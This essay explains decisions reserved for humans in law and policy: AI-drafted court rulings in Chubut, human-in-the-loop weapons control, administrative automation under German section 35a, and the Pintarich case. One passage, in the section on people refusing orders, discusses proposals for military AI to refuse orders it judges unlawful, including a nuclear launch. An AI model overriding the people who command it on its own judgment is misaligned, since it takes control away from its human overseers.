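# Decisions Reserved for Humans in Law and Policy

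## What it means to reserve a decision for humans

A reserved decision is one that a law, treaty or official policy allows only a human to make, even if a machine could make it. Such rules cover, among other things, killing in war, launching nuclear weapons, ruling on court cases, sentencing criminals, passing laws and voting. Many of these rules were written when no machine could have made these decisions. Now that AI systems draft rulings, score defendants and pick out targets, officials and courts have to work out what the rules require.

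A robbery case in Argentina illustrates the difficulty. On 4 June 2025 Carlos Rogelio Richeri, a criminal judge in the town of Esquel in Chubut province, sentenced Raúl Amelio Payalef to two and a half years in prison. Payalef's lawyer appealed over the evidence and the penalty. Just above the fourth part of the ruling, the appeal judges found a line that read "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". It came from a generative AI assistant, and Richeri had pasted it in along with the rest of the assistant's text. Point IV rejected the defence's objections to the two main pieces of evidence, which were camera footage and an expert's comparison of that footage with Payalef and his car.

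Richeri signed point IV, but the appeal judges did not think his signature settled who had decided it. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial. Nobody knew what Richeri had asked the assistant to do, so nobody could retrace his reasoning. He had also left the assistant's line in the text, so he had plainly not checked it with care. The judges wrote of a probability that Richeri had delegated the decision, but they did not find that the machine had made it. In a passage that appears in the AI Incident Database's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025), they wrote that they could not tell how much of the text was the AI's and how much was the judge's.

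On 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the ruling that had set aside Payalef's conviction (*Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*). It held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge has set down, not how the judge reached them. It also held that deliberation is secret, that a judge need not list the materials he used or discarded, and that a ruling belongs to the judge who signs it. The decision revived the conviction and sent Payalef's original appeal to a new panel.

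Both courts accepted the same rule, 2025 directives that forbid judges in Chubut to delegate decisions to AI, but they disagreed about what counts as deciding. That question matters well beyond the case of one careless judge. In the neighbouring province of Río Negro, the administrative courts produced 3,461 of 4,373 rulings with AI assistance in the first half of 2026, according to BarilocheOpina's *El 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026), and the judges remained formally responsible for every ruling.

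### The four parts of a reservation

What a reservation forbids depends on which decision it covers, which act counts as deciding, who counts as the human decider, and what help a machine may give. Many rules specify only one or two of these.

The Chubut directives reserve "judicial decisions" for humans, which certainly include the verdict. The Esquel judges took the term to include rulings on disputed evidence as well. That reading is sensible because a conviction can depend on what evidence the judge admits. But a long ruling contains dozens of smaller choices, and the directives do not specify which of these are reserved.

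The main dispute in Payalef's case was whether a judge decides by signing a ruling or by doing the weighing that should come before the signature. Anyone can check a signature, but a person can sign without having judged anything. Weighing is closer to what people want from a judge, but nobody else can observe it. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut required human control to be real, critical and prior to the ruling, but it also shielded the judge's deliberation from review, so a defendant has almost no way to find out whether that control took place. At least one American court seems to take a similar view. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) reported its ruling that judicial immunity, which shields judges from lawsuits over their judicial acts, covers a judge who allegedly left an order entirely to AI.

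Reserving a decision for humans usually means reserving it for a particular person. Many legal systems recognise a right to the "natural judge", meaning the judge whom the law designated before the case arose. In *Copiar y pegar*, Giammalva Bonfigli compares the Esquel annulment with a 2024 decision in which Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted AI in judging under certain conditions, and finds that both courts based their limits on this principle. A clerk's deciding the case would violate the principle just as a chatbot's deciding it would. Chubut's code of criminal procedure already forbade judges to delegate their functions to subordinate staff, and the Esquel judges cited that older provision alongside the AI directives.

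The directives allow judges to use AI to summarise information, generate ideas and write drafts, provided that a trained professional reviews the output before it enters the case.

### Three strengths

The last of those four parts, the help a machine may give, varies most from rule to rule and determines how strong a reservation is.

The weakest form bars machines only from issuing the decision. Software may still write the whole ruling and recommend the result, so long as a judge then makes it their own. Chubut and Spain both have this form. In Spain, the council that governs the judiciary adopted an instruction in January 2026 that stops AI from deciding, evaluating evidence or applying the law autonomously, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*.

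A bar on proposing goes further. A machine may not offer an outcome, a score or a draft for the human to adopt or reject, so the human has to form a view without first seeing a machine's answer. The machine may still transcribe a hearing, translate a document or search for precedents. Chubut does not impose this bar, and its directives expressly allow drafts.

The strictest way to reserve a decision for humans is to bar any use of AI in reaching it. Julien Neals, a US federal judge, had such a policy for generative AI in his office, but an intern used ChatGPT anyway, and Neals signed the resulting ruling. A clerk for another judge, Henry Wingate, did much the same in an office with no AI rules. The Washington Times (2025) reported both judges' explanations to the office that oversees the federal courts. A strict bar is evidently no easier to keep than a lax one, and may be harder, because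 a breach leaves little trace. The Esquel judges admitted that they would never have discovered Richeri's use of AI without the stray line.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials more often describe the human's part in terms of a "loop", a word from control engineering. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase in a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The current vocabulary has three terms:

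- With a human *in the loop*, the system acts only after a person has approved the particular action.
- With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts with no further human intervention once someone has activated it.

A rule that bars a machine from issuing a decision ordinarily requires a human in the loop. A supervisor on the loop can veto the machine's choice, but if she does nothing, that choice takes effect, and it is hard to say that she made it.

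DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, wants the Pentagon to drop these terms. He objects that whether someone is "in the loop" depends on which process is being considered. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, because she steers and can switch the system off. If the process is keeping a safe distance, she is only on the loop. He also objects that the phrase "in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of the human's part, so an officer who approves every item unread still qualifies.

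A finer scale helps with this. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, adapt one that the roboticist Noel Sharkey devised for weapons. It has five levels:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a human can override it.
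5. A program selects and attacks with no human involvement.

Levels 2 and 3 both have a human in the loop, but choosing from a list at level 2 takes more judgement than approving or rejecting a single name at level 3. A rule that barred software from making proposals would exclude both and leave only level 1. Amoroso and Tamburrini had courts as well as armies in mind, and the scale applies to courts fairly easily. Software can offer a judge a range of possible outcomes, as at level 2, or one finished ruling to sign, as at level 3.

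Governments use the vocabulary inconsistently. A 2024 White House framework, quoted by DiNapoli, forbids federal agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this phrase does not mean a human in the loop. A commander may assess the situation, deploy the weapon and let it find its own targets.

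### Rights to human review, and bans on a technology

A reservation differs from a right to human review, which belongs to the person affected by the decision and can be given up. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects but makes an exception where the person explicitly consents, so someone who wants an instant answer on a loan may accept one from a machine. But nobody can consent to a conviction by software in a court where the law reserves convictions for judges. Rights to review also tend to apply only after a machine has decided, whereas a reservation applies from the outset.

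The Esquel annulment illustrates the difference. Payalef's lawyer had complained about the evidence and the penalty but had not raised AI. The judges annulled the ruling on their own initiative and called due process a guarantee that no one can renounce. The higher court then confirmed that the directives bind every judge in the province, but it would void a ruling only where a breach had substantially harmed a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete prejudice. A judge in Chubut can therefore be disciplined for breaking the rules on AI while his ruling stands. More generally, a reservation can be binding yet have little effect on decisions that breach it.

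A reservation also differs from a ban on a technology. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance against facial recognition barred city departments from using the technology for nearly any purpose, but left them free to use other software in the same decisions. A reservation applies to the decision itself, so it covers any tool, including those that do not exist yet. The two nearly coincide for autonomous weapons, because such a weapon is usually defined as a system that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, and selecting and engaging targets is the decision people want to reserve.

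### Older reservations

Long before AI, lawmakers specified who may make certain decisions. American federal agencies hire private firms for a great deal of work, but they may not contract out an "inherently governmental function". *Inherently Governmental Functions and Department of Defense Operations* (Luckey, Grasso and Manuel, 2009) defines this as a function that federal employees must perform because it is "intimately related to the public interest". The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) gives twenty examples, including directing criminal investigations, adjudicating (except in arbitration and similar proceedings), commanding troops, determining foreign policy and awarding federal contracts.

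The list distinguishes between performing a function and helping with it. A contractor may serve as a technical adviser to the board that picks a supplier, but may not vote on the board. Contractors may help prepare responses to freedom-of-information requests, but an official must approve any response that requires judgement. The regulation reserves even the drafting of congressional testimony for officials, which in effect bars contractors from proposing what it should say. Because ordinary support work can gradually come close to a reserved function, an agency must also consider, before it signs a contract, how far the circumstances restrict the discretion, responsibility or accountability of the officials who will use the contractor's work. Most of the present worry about AI recommendations is that they could restrict the people who use them in the same way.

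The replacement is not automatic, though, because the regulation separates officials from contractors and does not mention machines, so it would not obviously stop an agency from running its own software. Its wording is also under revision. Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025), a law firm's marked-up copy of an interim rewrite, shows that the rewrite still includes the subpart on these functions and still requires agency heads to keep them out of contracts. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, lists Part 7 among proposed rules that were open for comment until 23 July 2026.

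Section 141(b) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, which governs a large share of big American companies, requires every member of a board of directors to be a natural person (a human being). This excludes both other companies and AI systems from the board. The rule determines who can be a director but almost nothing about how directors decide. Delaware directors may rely in good faith on reports from officers and expert advisers, and section 141(b) does not stop them from voting as a program recommends at every meeting.

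### Six reserved domains

The table lists the main domains by the kind of rule that usually applies and by its strength. Practice differs between and within countries.

| Domain | Kind of rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative discretion | Statutes, such as Germany's, that permit full automation only where the official has no discretion | Bar on issuing, for discretionary decisions only |
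| Judging | Constitutional guarantees, procedure codes and court directives | Usually a bar on issuing; some judges bar any use in their own offices |
| Sentencing | Sentencing law and appeal rulings that leave the penalty to a judge | Bar on issuing; many US courts may consult risk scores, statistical estimates of reoffending |
| Lawmaking and voting | Constitutions and election laws that give seats and votes to people | Bar on issuing; AI may draft and advise |
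| Lethal force | Military policy, such as the Pentagon directive, with international rules under negotiation | In the US, weaker than a bar on issuing: a person must judge the use of force but need not approve each target |
| Nuclear launch | Executive policy, such as the 2024 White House framework | Bar on issuing, extended to critical steps that inform or carry out the president's decision |

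## Reasons for keeping a decision in human hands

People have different reasons for wanting humans to make decisions as varied as passing a law, launching a missile and paroling a prisoner, and seven come up repeatedly. Some are *performance-based*, meaning they depend on machines deciding worse than people and would no longer apply if machines came to decide better. The rest are *performance-independent* and would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

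Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Deciding, as he used the word, is calculation, which a programmer can eventually get a computer to do. Choosing takes judgement, which draws on emotion and on having lived a human life. He thought computers ought not to do some tasks even if engineers could make them capable of it. In practice deciding and choosing are hard to separate, since a judge who passes sentence does both, and computers now do many things that seemed to require judgement in 1976. But Weizenbaum was right that a machine's ability to make a decision is not enough to justify letting it do so.

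### The decision cannot be undone

According to the argument from irreversibility, people should make the decisions whose errors are permanent. An agency that underpays someone can pay the difference later, but nobody can revive a person whom a soldier shot by mistake. The argument depends on the premise that people sometimes notice that something is badly wrong when a machine does not.

That premise may not stay true. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), find it plausible that humans catch disastrous errors that machines miss, but they expect the argument to "wear thin as technology evolves". If machines err less than humans, the fact that a decision is irreversible becomes a reason to let machines make it. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, gave an example in his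 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter or a civilian may shoot at once to save himself, whereas a robot could move closer and shoot only if the stranger fires first. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision over a right to a human one.

A defender of human control can answer that a flaw in a program recurs in every copy, unlike one frightened soldier's mistake. People also decide more slowly, which gives others time to object. Both points are sound, but they still concern which arrangement does less damage, so this reason is performance-based. It also applies to irreversible harms other than killing, such as a year spent in prison.

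### There is no single right answer

One argument for keeping a decision in human hands applies to questions that have no single right answer. Either a defendant was at the scene of a robbery or he wasn't, even if nobody ever finds out, but within a wide range no sentence for the robbery is uniquely correct. A machine therefore cannot choose within that range more accurately than a person can. Somebody still has to choose, and the argument holds that it should be a person.

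By contrast, the philosophers Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automating decisions can make people freer. They rely on Philip Pettit's idea of domination, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with her choices, even if he never uses it. A law that leaves the answer open gives an official some of that power. Police officers who may search people on "reasonable suspicion" have a good deal of it, since the standard is vague and the authorities often defer to the officer. A machine that applies a fixed rule doesn't decide according to mood, and people don't need to win its favor.

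When a fixed rule replaces officials' case-by-case decisions, the people who design the rule make the choice instead. Sparks and Jayaram still think this is an improvement, because the designers choose in general terms and in advance. However, a fixed rule cannot respond to a case nobody foresaw. Re and Solow-Niederman, two legal scholars, expect AI in the courts to change what people want from judges as well. They think that because AI is efficient and looks impartial, it would encourage a shift from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgement, to "codified justice".

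The argument that some decisions have no right answer does not depend on machines being worse than humans at making them, but it is incomplete. If no answer is right, a coin toss would do as well as a judge, so anyone who prefers the judge needs a further reason. The Spanish jurist Juli Ponce Solé, for instance, appeals to the empathy of human officials, but then it matters again whether machines would do worse.

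### Someone must be answerable

The best-known version of this argument concerns war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Had a human done this, it would be a war crime, and Sparrow wants to know who should stand trial. His argument runs as follows:

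1. It is ethical to fight with a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. Nobody can justly answer for the deaths that a sufficiently autonomous weapon causes.
3. So it is unethical to use such a weapon.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. Killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. For the second premise, he considers who might be held responsible. The programmers built a system that learns, so they could neither predict nor control what it did. The commander sent it into battle but did not pick its targets. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to bear the blame. The philosopher Andreas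 Matthias had already named this kind of situation a *responsibility gap*. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his 2004 definition, in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the child-soldier comparison against Sparrow. Killings by children in the Lord's Resistance Army, an armed group in central Africa, are clearly the responsibility of its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who armed the children. Someone who gives a learner driver the keys and lets her drive off alone is likewise responsible if she crashes. In their view, whoever deploys a half-competent robot is responsible in the same way. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion and looks for responsibility in the military chain of command. *Agency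 and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the responsibility gap a mirage. It argues that designers, deployers and operators each answer for their own part, so automation concentrates human responsibility.

These replies work well against reckless deployment, but less well when a carefully tested system with an excellent record kills the wrong person, because then nobody has been negligent. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody is at fault in such a case, just as nobody is at fault for the deaths when a once-in-300-years flood destroys a bridge built to the proper standard. They argue that what matters is whether a technology distributes its risks fairly. But a weapon selects its target, unlike a collapsing bridge, and a family whose son it singled out may reasonably want more than a statement that the error rate was acceptable.

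The need for someone to answer for a decision is a weaker reason to have a human make it than it seems. Government ministers answer for thousands of decisions they never saw, so the law could name a person to answer for a machine without requiring her to make its decisions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that the state and third parties should be able to hold either the AI or its owner accountable. Sparrow objects that naming the commander would punish her for something she could not control, which is a serious objection to criminal punishment but a weaker one to compensation. Whatever its strength, the accountability reason is performance-independent, because it applies however rarely the machine goes wrong.

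### Dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues that nobody may give a machine the authority to start using lethal force without a human judgement of its legitimacy "in each and every case" (Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*). Heyns made a similar argument in a report quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2013), a campaign for a ban. He asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, and wrote that if it is, nothing can justify using them, "no matter the level of technical competence at which they operate". The idea behind this is that whoever decides to kill a person owes that person recognition as a human being. On this view, a machine wrongs even a lawful target because it cannot give that recognition.

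Supporters apply the same thought to civilian life. Automated Decision Research's *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022) quotes a European Union expert group's guidelines against treating people "merely as objects to be sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". Human bureaucracies have done most of those things for centuries, so the offence may lie more in the treatment than in who or what carries it out.

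Weapons raise the same difficulty. Amanda Sharkey (2018) points out that other weapons also compromise dignity, and she advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. An artillery shell cannot recognise the people it kills, and a soldier who fires at coordinates from a distant command centre may know nothing about them. It is hard to say why he shows them more respect than a programmer who has carefully limited a weapon to lawful targets. Heyns would presumably reply that someone should at least think about the particular killing. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* reports his view that taking any human life deserves "as a minimum some deliberation". That demand is reasonable, but much human killing in war also fails to meet it. I suspect most people would also rather face a careful machine than a panicking soldier. The dignity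 argument does not depend on how well machines perform, and its supporters have done least to settle how much it should weigh against lives saved.

### The judge could be in the dock

A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day be tried for theft herself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call this *role-reversibility* and regard it as part of democratic equality, because people who judge should be subject to the same kind of judgement. It makes a juror think "there but for the grace of God". They argue that because a machine cannot be convicted or imprisoned, it should not sit in judgement, even if it outperforms people in every measurable way. They think role-reversibility explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep juries, but they do not claim that juries arose because of it.

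Humans do not always meet this standard. A judge who orders a foreigner's deportation is usually a citizen who cannot be deported. Drone pilots far from the battlefield do not face the risks they impose, and Heyns's report questions whether "war" is still the right word when one side is in no danger.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects more generally that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. If the purpose of making judges subject to their own law is to discourage cruelty, for example, a judge with no cruel impulses may not need the discouragement.

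Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system, that role-reversibility makes it easier, and that it is impossible to automate even in principle. A summary of Brennan-Marquez's February 2026 lecture, in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes the milder claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate", which is easier to defend. A program could certainly reduce some sentences below what the offenders deserve. Whether that would count as mercy depends on whether mercy has to come from someone who could need it, which is close to the point in dispute.

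### A people must govern itself

One reason to keep lawmaking in human hands rests on the premise that laws are legitimate because citizens make them, or at least choose the people who do and can dismiss them. This reason is performance-independent, meaning that it does not depend on the quality of the laws. If a country automatically enacted laws written by a program, its people would no longer be governing themselves, even if the laws were better, by the citizens' own standards, than any parliament could write.

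One objection is that a people might freely vote to let the program legislate. Countries already let central banks set interest rates, and few people think they have given up self-government by doing so. But those countries can take the power back. If self-government is the concern, citizens most need to keep the ability to revoke a delegation, along with the votes and offices they would use to do so.

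The argument is much weaker for decisions that apply laws. An official who lets her own preferences influence a ruling substitutes her will for the voters', and Sparks and Jayaram suggest that well-designed automated systems could be "the ideal public servants" because they have no will of their own. Such a system can reduce domination only if the people's representatives introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept. These conditions assume a working democracy, so automating the application of laws depends on people keeping control over making them.

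### People can refuse

A ruler who wants to fire on protesters needs people to do it, and they may refuse. On this argument, human deciders are a check on whoever gives the orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to every institution that depends on human cooperation.

Machines could refuse orders too. Grimal and Pollard's 2021 paper *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* proposed that military AI should test each order for lawfulness and reject those that came from human flaws such as revenge. The paper works through several scenarios in which a machine refuses to carry out a nuclear launch, and compares the refusal to the system that stops a pilot from stalling an aircraft. Human refusal is also less dependable than the argument implies. Grimal and Pollard note that an American soldier may disobey only an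 order that is clearly unlawful, while German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and serve a military purpose.

One reason to keep soldiers human is that they can refuse unlawful orders. If the aim is to stop individual unlawful orders, this reason depends on how reliably humans refuse them, and a good enough machine might be more reliable than a frightened conscript. But whoever controls the software controls which orders it rejects, and could change that for every unit overnight, while a ruler with a human army has to secure the obedience of thousands of people. Better machines would not replace this check on the ruler, because it comes from spreading power among many people.

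Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, defend a different freedom, that of not using force the law allows. They retell George Orwell's story of seeing an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War run along a trench in full view, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because the man was holding up his trousers. Shooting would have been lawful, but the laws of war never require attacks on legitimate targets, whereas an autonomous weapon might attack every lawful target it found. Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that such weapons may obey the law better than soldiers, so their reason does not depend on how well the weapons perform. They concede that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh the loss of choice, and that a weapon programmed to hold back would weaken their case, although its restraint would still be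 scripted.

### Four hard cases

The table sorts the seven reasons and shows whether each supports a human decider in four cases.

| Reason | Depends on machines being worse? | Calculating a pension | Missile defence of a ship | Parole | Small unpaid debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be undone | Yes | No | Often the reverse | Cuts both ways | No |
| No single right answer | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
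| Answerability | No | Weakly | Weakly | Yes | Weakly |
| Dignity | No | No | If people are in the target | Yes | Weakly |
| Role-reversibility | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-government | No | No | No | Weakly | No |
| Refusal | For unlawful orders, yes; as a check on power, no | Weakly | No | Weakly | Weakly |

The pension is the easiest decision to automate. Where a formula fixes the amount from a claimant's age and contributions, an agency can correct mistakes, and a human decision-maker adds little beyond a route of appeal. But choosing the formula involves deciding how much workers should pay to support the retired. That question has no single right answer, and self-government is a strong reason to leave it to a legislature.

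On American cruisers, the Phalanx system automatically detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles and aircraft. Waiting for someone to approve each shot could get the crew killed, so the risk of irreversible harm favours letting the machine fire. Firing at a missile puts nobody's dignity at stake, but an aircraft may have people in it, and then the demand for deliberation conflicts with the need for speed. A supervisor may not resolve this conflict because, as Heyns warned, a machine can decide too fast for the power to override it to mean much. The captain can make a real decision earlier, when she judges what else is in the sky and whether to switch the system on, and she can fairly be held responsible for that decision.

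Most of the reasons support a human decision on parole, but parole is also where they conflict most. A prisoner whose release depends on a board has every incentive to please its members, the dependence that Sparks and Jayaram object to. A board with the discretion to show mercy can also act on a dislike of the prisoner. And if a risk score predicted violence better than the board did, the harm to future victims, which is also irreversible, would count in favour of using the score. In that case, keeping the board for the sake of mercy would mean accepting some loss of accuracy.

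Role-reversibility applies in full to the debt case, because a judge can owe a shop money as easily as anyone else. Yet the case seems a simple candidate for automation. The shop sues for a small sum, the customer admits that he has not paid, and both may care more about a quick, cheap ruling than about a judge's attention. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, whose central example is the criminal jury trial, could exclude small debts by limiting the principle to serious matters. But then the argument for a human judge would depend in large part on how serious the matter is.

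### Why no single reason gives the usual list

None of the seven reasons alone would produce the familiar set of reserved domains. Irreversibility would cover much surgery but leave out most lawmaking, since the next parliament can repeal a statute. The lack of a right answer covers sentencing but not most verdicts, which depend on facts. Dignity applies to killing and punishment but has little bearing on who drafts a tax law. Role-reversibility fits courts and legislatures better than it fits a general who will never face his own weapons. Self-government explains voting well but has almost nothing to do with whether a soldier should approve each shot. Refusal matters most where force is involved. Answerability could apply almost anywhere, but a government could often satisfy it by naming someone to answer for the machine. A case for human control of nuclear launch therefore needs different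 premises from a case for human parole boards, and better machines may undermine one without affecting the other.

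## Discretion as the limit on automated administrative decisions

Tax offices and benefit agencies decide far more cases than courts do, and most of those cases are routine. Many countries therefore let software decide some of them without an official. They commonly limit software to cases where the law dictates the answer and require a person to exercise any discretion the law leaves.

### Bound decisions and discretion

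A bound decision is one whose outcome the law fixes once the facts are known. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) give an example in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to an Australian Senate committee. If the law grants a benefit to everyone whom a certain database lists as a citizen, a clerk or a program can look up the name and decide without exercising judgment. If the law instead grants the benefit to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, somebody has to judge how likely each applicant is to become poor.

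*Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) uses an imaginary rule about fruit sellers to show that officials can have latitude at two points in a decision. Under the rule, a health authority that finds rotten fruit in a shop may close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the matter in the local newspaper. The inspector must judge whether the fruit is "rotten", which the rule does not define, and then choose a penalty.

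German lawyers call the freedom to choose a penalty discretion (*Ermessen*) and the freedom to judge whether a legal condition is met a margin of appreciation (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). German law grants a margin of appreciation only in particular areas, such as the marking of examinations. Everywhere else, a vague condition officially has one correct reading, and a court can substitute its own reading for the official's. A German decision can therefore depend on a very vague word and still count as bound.

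### Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act

Germany has had a general rule on fully automated decisions since 1 January 2017, when, as Ludwigs and Velling explain, a law modernising tax procedure added section 35a to the Administrative Procedure Act. The section, which Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces, is one sentence long. It concerns administrative acts, which are binding rulings by an authority on individual cases, such as a permit or a fee notice. An agency that wants to automate one has to work through four points:

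1. Section 35a applies only if the whole act is automated. If an official approves each ruling, the section does not restrict the software that prepared it.
2. Some other legal provision must permit full automation for this kind of act. Section 35a does not itself give that permission.
3. The authority must have no discretion over the outcome.
4. It must have no margin of appreciation over the conditions either.

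For example, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets Germany's regional broadcasters automatically issue notices for the public broadcasting fee that households pay. It also repeats the rule against automating decisions that involve discretion or a margin of appreciation.

A fixed procedure can still miss something important about a case. When the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg added section 35a to the state's procedure law, it also required authorities to consider any relevant facts someone reports that the automated process would not pick up. The federal act contains the same duty. In practice, the software needs a way to pass such cases to a person.

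Section 35a is ordinary statutory law, so more specific provisions can depart from it, and two important ones do. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code covers tax assessments, and section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code covers social benefits. Both provisions make no mention of discretion and allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. A taxpayer can supply such a reason by writing in a free-text field on her return.

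### One tax bill, two decisions

Suppose a self-employed carpenter in Germany files her tax return online. A program compares her figures with data from banks and insurers, applies the rates and issues an assessment for €9,000. The decision is bound, meaning that an official could not have lowered the amount out of sympathy or raised it out of dislike.

A month later her workshop burns down, the insurer refuses to pay, and she asks the tax office to waive the €9,000. Section 227 of the Fiscal Code allows the office to waive all or part of a tax if collecting it would be inequitable in the individual case. An official now has to consider whether payment would ruin her, whether she was careless about the insurance, and whether giving her more time would be enough. Two conscientious officials could reach different decisions, and both could be lawful. Germany's highest courts treat the whole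 question, including what counts as inequitable, as discretionary.

The permission to automate assessments does not cover this waiver, so an official has to decide whether to grant it. A program could still work out what the carpenter can afford and give the official the figure.

### Other places to draw the line

Finland divides decisions more finely. Its 2023 amendments to the Administrative Procedure Act let an authority automate a matter that needs no case-by-case assessment, or one in which a human has already made that assessment. A Finnish official could in principle judge that the carpenter's hardship was genuine, then let a program calculate the relief and issue the decision. The program must follow rules that people wrote in advance, which excludes systems that derive their own rules from data. Catalonia's rule is closer to Germany's and limits automation to acts that can be programmed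 using objective criteria.

Sweden does not use discretion as a limit on automated administrative decisions. Its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2018, lists automatic decisions alongside those made by one official or by several, with no exception for discretion. The limits come instead from agencies' general duties to be objective and give reasons.

Canada's 2019 federal directive on automated decision-making classifies systems by their likely impact on people's rights, health and economic interests. At the two highest of its four levels, a human must make the final decision. This requirement covers cases that a discretion test misses, such as stopping someone's only income, which may involve no discretion but can do more harm than refusing a small discretionary grant.

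France's Constitutional Council was more concerned with the kind of software agencies use. In June 2018 (decision 2018-765 DC), it upheld a law allowing automated administrative decisions about individuals, provided the agency has enough command of the algorithm to explain to the person in detail how it worked. An agency therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. A model that engineers freeze after training does not revise its own rules, but an agency that could not explain the model's output would still fail the Council's test.

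### Does a decision need a mind?

All these rules assume that a machine can make a decision in the legal sense. An Australian tax dispute put that in doubt. Joseph Pintarich had filed several years' returns late, and by November 2014 he owed about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest, which the law allows in special circumstances or where it is "otherwise appropriate". An official named Ian Celantano discussed payment with Pintarich and then typed some details into a template, from which a computer generated a letter. Celantano did not read the letter before it was sent. It offered to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, described as including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid. The office later told him that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed most of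 the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia read the letter as Pintarich had, as an offer to settle the whole debt, but they found against him by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it, and that no such decision had been made. Celantano had decided only to give Pintarich more time. He wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so large a sum, so he had never considered doing it.

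Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that an official with the necessary authority makes a decision when he does something that other people would take to be a decision. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates and then signs without checking, missing an error in it. The official could not later disown such a letter by saying he had meant something else. Kerr added that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", since government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

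In this case, the majority's rule protected the tax office from the consequences of using its own template and harmed a man who had relied on what the office wrote, even though the rule seems to protect human decision-making. Kerr's approach is fairer to the recipient and gives agencies a reason to check what their machines send out. The case did not settle whether a computer can decide when a statute says it may, because no statute allowed one to waive interest. The majority expected such situations to be rare. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, doubts this and mentions a 2017 count of 29 provisions that already let computers make decisions for federal agencies. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

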